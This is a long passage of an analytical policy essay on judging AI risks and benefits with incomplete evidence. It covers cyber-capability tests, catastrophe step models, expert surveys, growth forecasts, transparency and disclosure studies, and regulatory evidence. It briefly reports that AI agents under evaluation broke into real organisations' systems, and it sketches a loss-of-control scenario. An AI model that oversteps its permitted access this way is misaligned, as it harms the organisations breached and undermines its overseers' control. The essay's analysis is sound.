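Capability tests have been a better guide to computer security. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether a new, faster trend has begun.

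AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In later tests, Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to break into a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

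Within months of these tests, the public learned that AI agents had entered the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. An official who had read the test results would have had good reason to think such an attack was possible. No one could have predicted from the results which organisation would be hit, or that the attackers would be agents under evaluation rather than criminals.

The tests probably worked better here because a simulated network is much like a real one, although a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut the system down. Both networks consist of software, and breaking into either requires no physical work. In biology, getting from a correct answer on a screen to a laboratory result takes a great deal of manual work.

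Extrapolating from a trend is riskier than reporting a test result. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 8 months, it will grow 8-fold in two years, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow 34-fold. AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months within three months.

The same results also predict a benefit, because people who can find weaknesses in software can fix them. Mythos Preview found severe weaknesses in all the major web browsers and operating systems, and Anthropic let several organisations use it to secure their own systems before any public release. Whether defenders or attackers gain more will depend on who gets access first and how quickly people install the fixes, neither of which a test of the model can measure.

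### Multiplying the steps

Researchers cannot run a trial of a disaster, but they can list the steps it would require and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps: someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI system, its goals conflict with people's, the safeguards fail, and nobody can regain control. The table shows what three people would conclude if each used one probability for all four steps.

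| Probability of each step | Probability of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 24% |

The first and last differ by a factor of about 30, though they might find each other fairly reasonable at any single step. A model like this is most useful for showing which step people disagree about, so that they can look for evidence on it. Its final number is less trustworthy, because the model covers only the routes to disaster that somebody thought to include, and because people easily forget that the steps are connected. For instance, if an AI system's goals do conflict with people's, its safeguards may also be more likely to fail.

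Very uncertain inputs create a further problem. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an older essay-contest entry by Bates, calculated a risk of about 1.6% that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, but argued that averages are misleading when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is 3.4%, which is not close to any of the three. It is the right figure for calculating expected harm, but an official who hears only "3.4%" will not realise that the risk is probably tiny but may be very large.

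Step models are just as useful for estimating benefits. Before an AI-designed drug helps anyone, it has to pass human trials, win approval and reach patients. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. Suppose AI doubles the number of candidates ready for trials from 100 to 200 a year. If the new candidates are as good as the old ones and all of them can be tested, about 20 would eventually be approved instead of 10. If there are only enough money and volunteers to test 120, about 12 would be approved, so doubling the number of candidates would add only two drugs.

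### Asking the experts

The remaining method is to ask people what they expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

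On average, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% when the experts imagined practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

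The definition of a catastrophe partly explains these alarming numbers. It included any event that caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of annual world output. A loss of that size would be very serious, but it is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and its participants put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

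The choice of experts probably matters too. The experts know a lot about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting. Many volunteered, and of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only a fifth completed the survey. People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it.

Readers also cannot combine the risks into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because the researchers did not ask how the risks were related. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance would be 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it could be as low as 10%.

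The survey is better evidence of how the risks rank than of how large they are, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise the ratings of all 24. Parts of the ranking are also uncertain, because different experts rated different risks. The survey asked only about harm, so it cannot show whether a rule would do more harm than good.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

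1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. If the justification is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where the number came from.
2. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, on a reliable theory, or on personal judgement.
3. There are no similar past events. An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of thousands of drivers like you. The extinction of animals and the industrial revolution tell us almost nothing about whether people will lose control of an AI system.
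4. There is no reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has anything comparable for technology and politics.
5. That leaves judgement, and people's judgements are far apart. In a tournament in 2022, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median was 3%. Among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, it was 0.38%.
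6. Track records cannot show whom to believe. Imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.
7. The estimates are probably too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction.

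They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, and should instead choose policies that would do good across a wide range of possible levels of risk, including negligible risk.

The most natural reply is that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them, as Aryeh Englander wrote in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander also asks why policies must be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, but need not be worthwhile if the risk is high.

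Their first premise is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and for that reason they decline to discuss whether forecasters might be underestimating the risk. But that premise is a political principle, not a finding about AI. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to keep people alive might put the burden on AI companies instead.

A government that refuses to put a number on a risk still makes a judgment about it. If it does nothing, it has in effect judged the risk to be small or the remedies to be worse. Calling the risk "very unlikely" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one than a number, because one reader may take it to mean 10% and another one in a million.

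The sixth premise is correct but covers less than it seems to. Track records cannot distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says one in a million, but they are much better at distinguishing people who tend to say 1% from people who tend to say 30%. Forecasters who do well on other questions may still not do well on extinction, which is the third premise again.

Another reader pointed out that the essay had overlooked how a probability of extinction depends on what people do to prevent it. "Doing nothing" is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a good product. So even with a perfectly accurate probability, a government would not know how much a particular rule would reduce it.

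Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% is not a measurement, and that a government should not present it as one. They have not shown that the risk is low, and mostly don't claim to. Their argument applies equally to very optimistic predictions, such as that AI will end disease or poverty, because those aren't based on similar past events either.

### How well forecasters have predicted progress

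Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic changes, because people can check them within a few years. The 2022 tournament asked its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in particular risks, for many such forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

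The institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI progress. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, superforecasters had on average given a probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest the median expert on a newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

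Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if we are going to trust anyone's estimates of extinction risk, we should prefer the superforecasters', which are lower. But the superforecasters did worse at predicting AI progress, which is some reason to doubt their extinction estimates, though not a strong one. There were few AI questions, and anyone who was wrong about the general pace would have got most of them wrong. A person can also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it is dangerous.

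If progress is faster than experts expect, both the harms and the benefits may come sooner. A government that plans around the median expert forecast should probably allow for having less time than the forecast suggests.

### How much will AI add to growth?

Forecasts of the economic benefit disagree as much as forecasts of catastrophe do. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a well-known low estimate. It multiplies three estimates for the US economy: the share of work, weighted by economic value, that consists of tasks AI could affect (about 20%), the share of that work for which firms would find AI worthwhile within ten years (about 23%), and the fall in total costs where they used it (about 14%).

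0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade. He thought even that was probably too high, because early studies had looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework but read the evidence differently, and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much. The estimates can differ this much because the formula multiplies its inputs. Suppose AI could affect 50% of work instead of 20%, firms used it for 60% of that work, and costs fell by 30%. The gain over the decade would then be 9%. None of these changes is absurd, and together they make the result almost 14 times as large.

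Later estimates range from about twice Acemoglu's to well above Aghion and Bunel's. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. The OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points from a sample of conversations with its model Claude, then lowered this to about 1.0 in January 2026 after allowing for tasks Claude failed to complete.

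| Estimate | What it measures | Approximate addition per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP | 0.15 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.7 points |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Labour productivity | 1.0 point |

(Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so the rows are not strictly comparable.)

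All of these treat AI as a tool that makes some tasks cheaper. A few economists and AI researchers consider a much bigger change, in which AI can do nearly all work. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that the world economy could then grow by 30% a year, about ten times as fast as now, but thought nobody should be confident of it.

AI could speed up economic growth by letting owners reinvest in machines without running short of workers. At present, an economy that builds more machines eventually lacks people to work with them, but this would not happen if machines could do all the work. Suppose every dollar's worth of machines produced 40 cents a year after costs, and their owners spent three quarters of that on more machines. The stock of machines, and total output, would then grow by 30% a year. AI that did research could make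 growth faster still by improving each generation of machines.

The usual objection is that bottlenecks like those in software would appear throughout the economy. If people still had to do even a small share of essential tasks, those tasks would hold back everything else. But we can learn little from the software studies about systems that could also review and release software.

Most of the disagreement about growth is over how many tasks AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it, and whether the remaining human tasks will limit growth. Better information about AI progress would settle only the first question. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists mostly expected growth of no more than a few per cent a year even when asked to suppose that AI would advance rapidly, so their disagreement with the 30% forecast was about economics as well as AI.

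GDP growth is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Acemoglu points out that some new AI products, such as those designed to manipulate people, could raise GDP while leaving people worse off. Free services that people value highly can benefit them more than GDP figures show.

### What a year of delay would cost

If AI is going to do a great deal of good, a rule that slows it down also harms people. The investor Marc Andreessen put this bluntly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths and that these were a form of murder. The argument beneath the rhetoric is reasonable. A delayed cure can lead to deaths just as a faulty product can, but no incident database will list them. Economists have made the same complaint about slow approval of medicines for decades.

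The income lost by delaying AI depends on which growth forecast is right. If AI would gradually make a $30 trillion economy 1% larger over ten years, a rule that delays this by one year lowers output by 0.1% in each of the ten years, or about $300 billion in total. If AI would make the economy 20% larger, the same delay costs about $6 trillion. Both figures ignore growth from other causes.

The same method can estimate how many lives would be lost by delaying advanced AI. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of the 8 billion people now alive. On this simple count, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, a reduction of less than 0.01 percentage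 points would be enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a much more careful version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are already alive, and compares building very advanced AI to a risky operation for someone with a fatal illness. He argues that since everyone now living will die without it, they might reasonably accept even a high risk of catastrophe if it could greatly extend their lives. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

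The case for waiting depends heavily on whose lives count. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might live in the future, and on that basis calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. People who agree on all the facts about AI can therefore disagree completely about whether to wait.

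How much risk people should accept also depends on what they hope to gain. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones found that if extra money matters less to people as they get richer, they should accept very little risk of extinction for higher incomes alone. They should accept much more if AI would also let them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way.

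Critics of the cost-of-delay argument mostly dispute its assumption that delaying a model by a year delays its benefits by a year. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued in later work that the benefits of AI arrive as fast as organisations change. A new drug spends years in human trials whether the model that designed it came out in March or September. A newer model also would not have helped the Kenyan clinics much if the officers had kept ignoring its warnings.

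A rule may also delay the risk without delaying much of the benefit. The software that helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers was a specialised system, so a rule about the most powerful general-purpose models would not have applied to it. But a badly written rule could burden hospitals without restricting those models.

Developing AI faster can also delay its benefits. After the accident at Chernobyl in 1986, several countries stopped building nuclear power stations, and Italy closed the ones it had. If an early disaster led governments to ban a whole class of AI systems, people might wait much longer for the benefits than they would have under a cautious rule. Nobody can put a reliable probability on that either, but any count of the deaths that a rule would cause should also include those that an accident would cause.

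## Why the knowledge is missing

Some facts about AI are unknown because they concern the future. Most of the other gaps come from four causes, which often occur together. Suppose a government wants to know whether chatbots help or harm children's learning.

- The science is immature. Researchers don't agree on how to measure what a pupil has learned when a chatbot helped with the homework.
- The data are private. Only the companies know how many children use their chatbots, and whether they ask for explanations or for finished essays.
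- Nobody is paid to collect the data. No single school gains enough from the answer to fund a large study, and the companies have little reason to.
- Research is slower than the technology. By the time someone has followed a class for two years, the pupils are using a different chatbot.

Governments can do most about private data, which they can order companies to share, and about work that no one is paid to do, which they can fund. They can speed up research somewhat, but a study of what children remember after two years takes at least two years. They can do least about immature science, because money and data help but a law can't make researchers agree on what the results mean.

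### An unsettled science

Research on social media shows how long such disagreements can last. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that observational studies often find worrying links between social media and harm, while randomised trials tend to find small or conflicting effects, or none. Both methods can mislead. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, which would make social media look harmful even if it were not. But a teenager who gives it up for a month-long trial still has friends who use it, so the trial cannot show what would happen if they all stopped.

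A London inquest attributed the 2017 suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell to depression and "the negative effects of online content". Yet Orben and Matias (2025) point out in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that scientists are still debating whether and how digital technologies cause harm. The coroner and the sceptical scientists could both be right, since a product can be deadly for one girl and have almost no effect on the average user.

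Studies of AI could easily repeat these problems. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should fix the recurring faults in work on young people and the internet before the expected surge in studies on young people and AI.

More studies will not be enough unless someone works out what they show together. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, but there is still very little on what people use AI models for. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the research, but Bommasani knew of no established process for reaching a consensus on it.

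Bommasani would like NeurIPS to try a process modelled on the UN's climate panel, whose working groups discuss the evidence until they agree. Where they can't, they state their uncertainty in standard phrases tied to ranges of probability. This would help officials tell a real scientific dispute from a few loud dissenters. But AI researchers are not obviously the right people to settle questions about jobs or mental health, and Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money.

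### What developers know and why they keep it to themselves

Developers hold three kinds of records that a government would want. Usage logs contain what people asked and what the system replied. Internal tests show how a model behaved before release, sometimes without its safeguards. Incident records cover complaints, banned accounts, security breaches and agents that did things nobody asked them to do. With all three, an official could calculate some of the exposures and harm rates that Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate from market shares and charts.

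Companies have some good reasons for keeping these records private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing their names may not hide who they are. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Business customers may have paid for a promise of confidentiality, and rivals could learn from the logs which uses are growing.

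Other reasons for not publishing serve only the company. A developer that publishes its failure rate exposes itself to bad press and gives claimants evidence for a lawsuit, while a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer. OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts became the basis of an entry in the AI Incident Database, which a company that never counted such users would have avoided.

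The good reasons for keeping records private apply much less to totals. A company could publish the number of conversations it handles each month, or the share that concern self-harm, without exposing anyone's secrets. Where researchers need the records themselves, a government could let approved researchers examine them under strict conditions, as statistical offices often do with tax and health data. Some risk would remain, because researchers and regulators can be hacked too.

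Developers also lack some of the information that governments want. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, its developer receives no logs. Even a complete log covers only the conversation. It may show that a chatbot recommended seeing a doctor, but not whether the user went or got better. A government with access to private data would therefore learn more about exposure and how systems behave than about what happened to people afterwards.

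### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular attempt to score what AI companies make public. (A foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

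| Companies | Average score |
|---|---:|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Companies disclosed least about four of the index's 18 topics: their training data, the computing power they use for training, how people use the finished models, and what impact the models have. A government trying to measure realized harm and benefit most needs to know about usage and impact.

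Even a high score for impact would tell a government less than it might expect. Of the seven indicators under that heading, six ask who uses the model and in which products. Only one asks whether the company has published an assessment of the benefits. Earlier editions asked more directly about impact, for example which sectors of the economy a model affected. A company could now score six out of seven without having measured any effect on anyone. (Separate indicators, under monitoring, ask whether it discloses security incidents and misuse.)

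The drop from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. The researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added new companies, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A Brazilian news report, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), advises caution for the same reason. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

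Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and are now last and second to last. Harder questions can't easily explain the change in ranking, because all six companies faced the same ones.

IBM scored 95, so a large company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may insist on such information before signing a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is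 weakest, which is an argument for disclosure laws.

### What companies tell their investors

US law already requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors in their filings about "material" risks, including those from their AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that misleads investors can be sued. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings also warn the public about the harm that AI does.

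Researchers sorted 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after. In one case, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In another, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

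| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to who can make the company pay. A crash leads to lawsuits and recalls, which investors care about, while damage to public debate is spread over everyone and hardly anyone can sue over it.

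To check whether companies simply write more about system failures, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. They actually warned of 62% and 1%, respectively.

The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, a company can achieve this just by adding general warnings, for example that its AI may give inaccurate answers. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only about 1% of incidents led to a change in the filing that mentioned the incident. Similarly, companies' warnings about computer security used to be associated with later breaches, but this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include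 the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

The study has several limits. The incidents come mostly from news coverage, with the biases that brings. Three quarters of the original 9,001 incidents involve no company registered with the SEC, and the study leaves out OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on samples of 100. The researchers counted a match whenever the type of risk was the same, however vague the warning, so half is an upper limit on what companies disclosed. They also cannot tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company concealed the cost.

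Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should also have to disclose harms to other people, or that regulators should fine companies for those harms so that investors start to care. Either way, officials should not rely on a law written for investors to learn how everyone else is affected.

### Research that nobody pays for

Suppose a study of chatbots and learning would cost $2 million, and the answer would be worth $100,000 to each of 100 school districts. The study would be worth $10 million in total, but no district would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that another district paid. Research on AI's effects often has this problem, because anyone can use a published result whether or not they helped fund it.

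An AI developer could afford to study its product's effects, but it would pay the full cost and might learn that the product does harm. Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Matias, who runs a technology research group at Cornell, argue that large technology companies in effect leave safety research to universities and charities. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of their argument, these scientists have a fraction of the companies' resources, and the companies obstruct their access to data. In many other industries, the manufacturer does much of the safety testing itself.

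Academic incentives add to the problem. Bommasani observes that AI researchers get less prestige for surveys of existing work than for new findings, although officials often need surveys. Researchers also have no career reason to repeat the same measurement every year.

This is the easiest of the four causes to remove. Governments already pay for regular statistics on unemployment and crime, and could do the same for AI use and its effects. They could also charge developers a levy and let an independent body spend it, so the companies would pay for the research without choosing its questions.

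### Who supplies regulators with evidence

A government that doesn't collect its own evidence depends on what others send in. US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which well-funded companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proceedings about AI. They used a language model to extract every source a comment cited, then compared groups, controlling for comment length.

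| Who wrote the comment | Estimated sources cited at typical length |
|---|---:|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities and civil society groups cited well over twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of self-citations. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone allow industry to capture regulators.

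This is good evidence that businesses did not overwhelm these agencies with references, but weaker evidence about business influence. The researchers don't know what effect any comment had, and they cite earlier work in which businesses disproportionately influenced final rules. Companies can also lobby officials, testify to Congress and talk to the press.

Citation counts also miss the kind of information that gives companies their advantage. If a developer told an agency how often its model failed in private tests, it would have no publication to cite, so its citation count would be the same as if it had left the failure rate out. Yet that rate might be the most useful information in the proceeding. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses advocate for a position while civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the choice of policies. But they did not record which policies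 the comments supported, and advocates can also cite many sources.

The study also leaves out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. Such comments rarely contain research, but some may have come from people describing harm they had experienced.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. The share did not differ reliably between groups. Of the preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and more may follow. An official who relies on a preprint has to judge its methods without the help of reviewers, though it is not necessarily worse than a reviewed paper. Commenters who waited for peer review would often have missed the deadline or cited results about models that people no longer used.

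### Research that arrives too late

Orben and Matias argue that slow research is part of a cycle. Companies release a product to millions of people and spend too little on studying its safety. Independent scientists take up the work without enough money or data, so good evidence of the product's effects doesn't arrive in time. Governments then find it hard to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

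The products also keep changing. Matias says some change every day or week and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before it is finished. METR's first trial with developers and the laboratory trial with 153 novices went out of date quickly.

But some results remain useful after the model that was studied has been replaced. The finding that Kenyan clinical officers often ignored an AI assistant's warnings is as much about people as about software. Governments that want research to stay useful could fund more research on how people respond to AI.

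One of the remedies Orben and Matias propose is to create public registers where people can report harm from technology, as they already report polluted rivers. These would pick up complaints sooner than a journal could, but they would also attract false alarms and miss anyone who doesn't know they have been harmed. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which discusses Matias's work, gives the example of people who unknowingly pay more than others. Adding a question about AI to existing records, such as those on deaths or domestic violence, may work better because those records include cases whether or not anyone already suspected technology. Somebody still has to ask the question, though.

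They also want researchers to test possible remedies while they are still studying the harm. Suppose it takes two years to show that a chatbot feature harms teenagers, one year to agree on a remedy and two years to test it. It would then take five years to learn whether the remedy works. If researchers tested likely remedies from the start, they might know after two or three. Some money would be spent on remedies for harms that turned out not to exist, but that may be acceptable when the remedy is cheap and easy to reverse, such as a reminder to take a break. A trial that changes the feature for some users and not others can also help show whether the feature was harmful.

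To decide when such tests should begin, Orben and Matias suggest a standard of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or people from affected communities would set the threshold. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence. Withholding data would then make intervention more likely, whereas at present it can protect a company from regulation by keeping evidence scarce. The panel would have to distinguish companies that are hiding something from those protecting their users' privacy, which is another reason to create a safe way of sharing data first. Making a remedy compulsory for everyone might require more evidence than starting to test it.

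Another idea comes from chemistry, where an independent body ranks products by their potential for harm to give manufacturers a reason to develop safer ones. Ranking AI systems would be harder because, unlike chemicals, they can change after they are ranked.

### What official assessments leave out

Governments also commission summaries of the evidence, but each has a limited scope. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. After extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This is a sensible use of a limited number of experts, since uncertainty is greatest there. But an official who reads only the 2026 edition could conclude that bias and privacy had become less important, when they had only been left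 for others to cover.

US state committees have the opposite bias, since their reports discuss benefits in more depth than risks. This matters because states often set up these committees when legislators lack technical expertise. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had created one, but only 18 had published a report. They also cite research showing that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may not have caused those laws, since a state that already wanted to regulate AI would be more likely to set up a committee.

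An official cannot solve the problem by reading both the international report and the state reports. The international report focuses on the most advanced systems, while the state reports focus on uses such as health care and government services, so the risks described in one and the benefits described in the other often belong to different technologies.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could fill some of these gaps. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without recommending any. Bengio and colleagues mention the panel as one of the bodies that would consider broader concerns outside their own scope. But Bommasani wrote in 2025 that the panel's exact function was still unclear, and that President Trump's remarks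 at the UN that September might have jeopardised its role.

The panel's mandate lets it assess benefits and harms together, which few official assessments do. But it summarises existing research and does none of its own. If developers keep their usage data private and nobody pays for long-term studies, the panel will have little to summarise on many of the questions governments most want answered.

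## Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments have to decide what to allow while many of these gaps remain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The evidence dilemma over AI is a version of this problem.

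Control becomes harder because people build their lives and businesses around a technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He thought it was worst for technologies that take a long time to build, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are discovered quickly and cost little to correct, and to keep several alternatives going so that nobody depends on one. He did not think better prediction was the answer.

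Governments have controlled technological risks better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial countries let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up, partly because regulators already understood exhaust fumes, even when the engines were new. In aviation and nuclear power they understood the risks less well, but a few expert organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. Governments have done worse with newly discovered kinds of risk, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies that have no clear boundaries. General-purpose AI often has all three problems.

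### A model that its developer can switch off

Most of the best-known AI models run on their developers' computers, and people reach them over the internet. A developer can therefore change or withdraw a model for everybody at once, sometimes within hours. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, according to the blog post *Grounded*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By 9:59 pm nobody could use either model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

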